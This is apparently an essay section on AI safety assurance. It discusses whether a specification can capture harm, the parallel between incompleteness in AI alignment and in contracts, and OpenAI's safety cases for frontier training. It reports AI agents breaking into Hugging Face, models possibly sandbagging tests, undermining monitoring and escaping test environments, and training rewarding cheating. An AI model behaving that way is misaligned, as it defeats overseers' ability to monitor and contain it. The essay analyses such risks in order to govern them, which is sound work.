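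The success rate of human checks also needs measuring. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A reviewer can overlook an error or change a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Can a specification capture harm?

An airline can settle what its fare rules mean, but "do no harm" is much harder to define. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification can capture harm completely. Chemotherapy may help one patient recover and only add to another's suffering, so a list of harmful actions can't simply include it or leave it out.

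Young presents the claim as a theorem of information theory. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to the theorem, if the true standard of harm lies outside the specification, then

I(O;I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch assumes this conclusion by starting from the premise that an external standard contains information the specification lacks. But a designer can copy an external standard exactly. If the owner of a storage room decides that temperatures above 50 degrees are harmful, and the designer writes that rule down, no uncertainty remains. The theorem also fails when nothing in the domain is harmful. H(O) is then 0, so I(O;I) would have to be negative, which is impossible for mutual information.

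Young proposes dividing I(O;I) by H(O) to measure safety, with a lower ratio indicating a more dangerous system. This can rank systems wrongly. A checker that refuses every action gets the most dangerous score, 0, because its verdict never changes and so removes no uncertainty. Refusing an action can itself cause harm, for instance when a valve must open to relieve pressure. But where inaction is safe, designers don't need a complete account of harm, because they can write rules that forbid some harmless actions along with all the harmful ones. Ammann recommends this kind of over-approximation for world models. Whether anyone can find useful rules like these for an AI system with broad tasks is a practical question.

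Young's example of medical triage is more persuasive. A doctor must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. People can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about which choice does less harm. A better translation into logic won't settle the disagreement, so someone with authority has to choose.

### The comparison with incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare designing an AI system's reward with writing an employment contract. Most contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, detailed drafting is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify some conditions.

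One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. They therefore propose research on AI systems that can use such norms to interpret incomplete instructions.

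A contract is incomplete in this sense if it has no suitable provision for some situation. Drafting can partly fix this kind of incompleteness, which is different from deductive incompleteness. The clause "in any other situation, stop and ask" covers every case that the rest of the contract omits, but it works only if the system recognises that a situation is new and somebody gives a good answer in time.

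The comparison also has limits. A worker who breaks a vase may have to pay for it or lose her job, but an AI system doesn't pay damages. A court can hear both sides before deciding what a vague term meant, while a fixed policy checker applies only the formulas somebody gave it earlier. In the Air Canada case, people had to decide who was responsible.

### Safety cases for AI training

Engineers in other industries approve systems without a complete formal specification. They often prepare a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a chemical plant might combine a proof about the control software with test results for the valves and evidence that the operators know how to respond to a leak.

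In 2024, the AI company Anthropic explored the idea for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, the developers also couldn't rule out that the model could deliberately do badly in tests or undermine monitoring.

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

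The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines with three groups of safeguards. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, contain the model in secure test environments, and monitor it for misaligned actions. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

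*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the review would work. Another employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin pausing all affected runs.

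This procedure provides assurance in advance without a closed formal system. New evidence can overturn an earlier approval, and people can change the standards. But no machine can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, so reviewers may accept a bad argument. The individual vetoes make this less likely because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. However, all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

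A safety case can also leave out a danger nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries that they rely on lists. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

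- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are about particular models and the available evidence, not everything a future model might do. Finding no attempts in the internal records is also weak evidence unless those records would show an attempt. thezvi adds that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

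OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape the test environments to find weaknesses. This gives more direct evidence about containment than a list of precautions, but it can't show that a more capable model would also fail to escape.

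InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a similar requirement that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its published scores come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.
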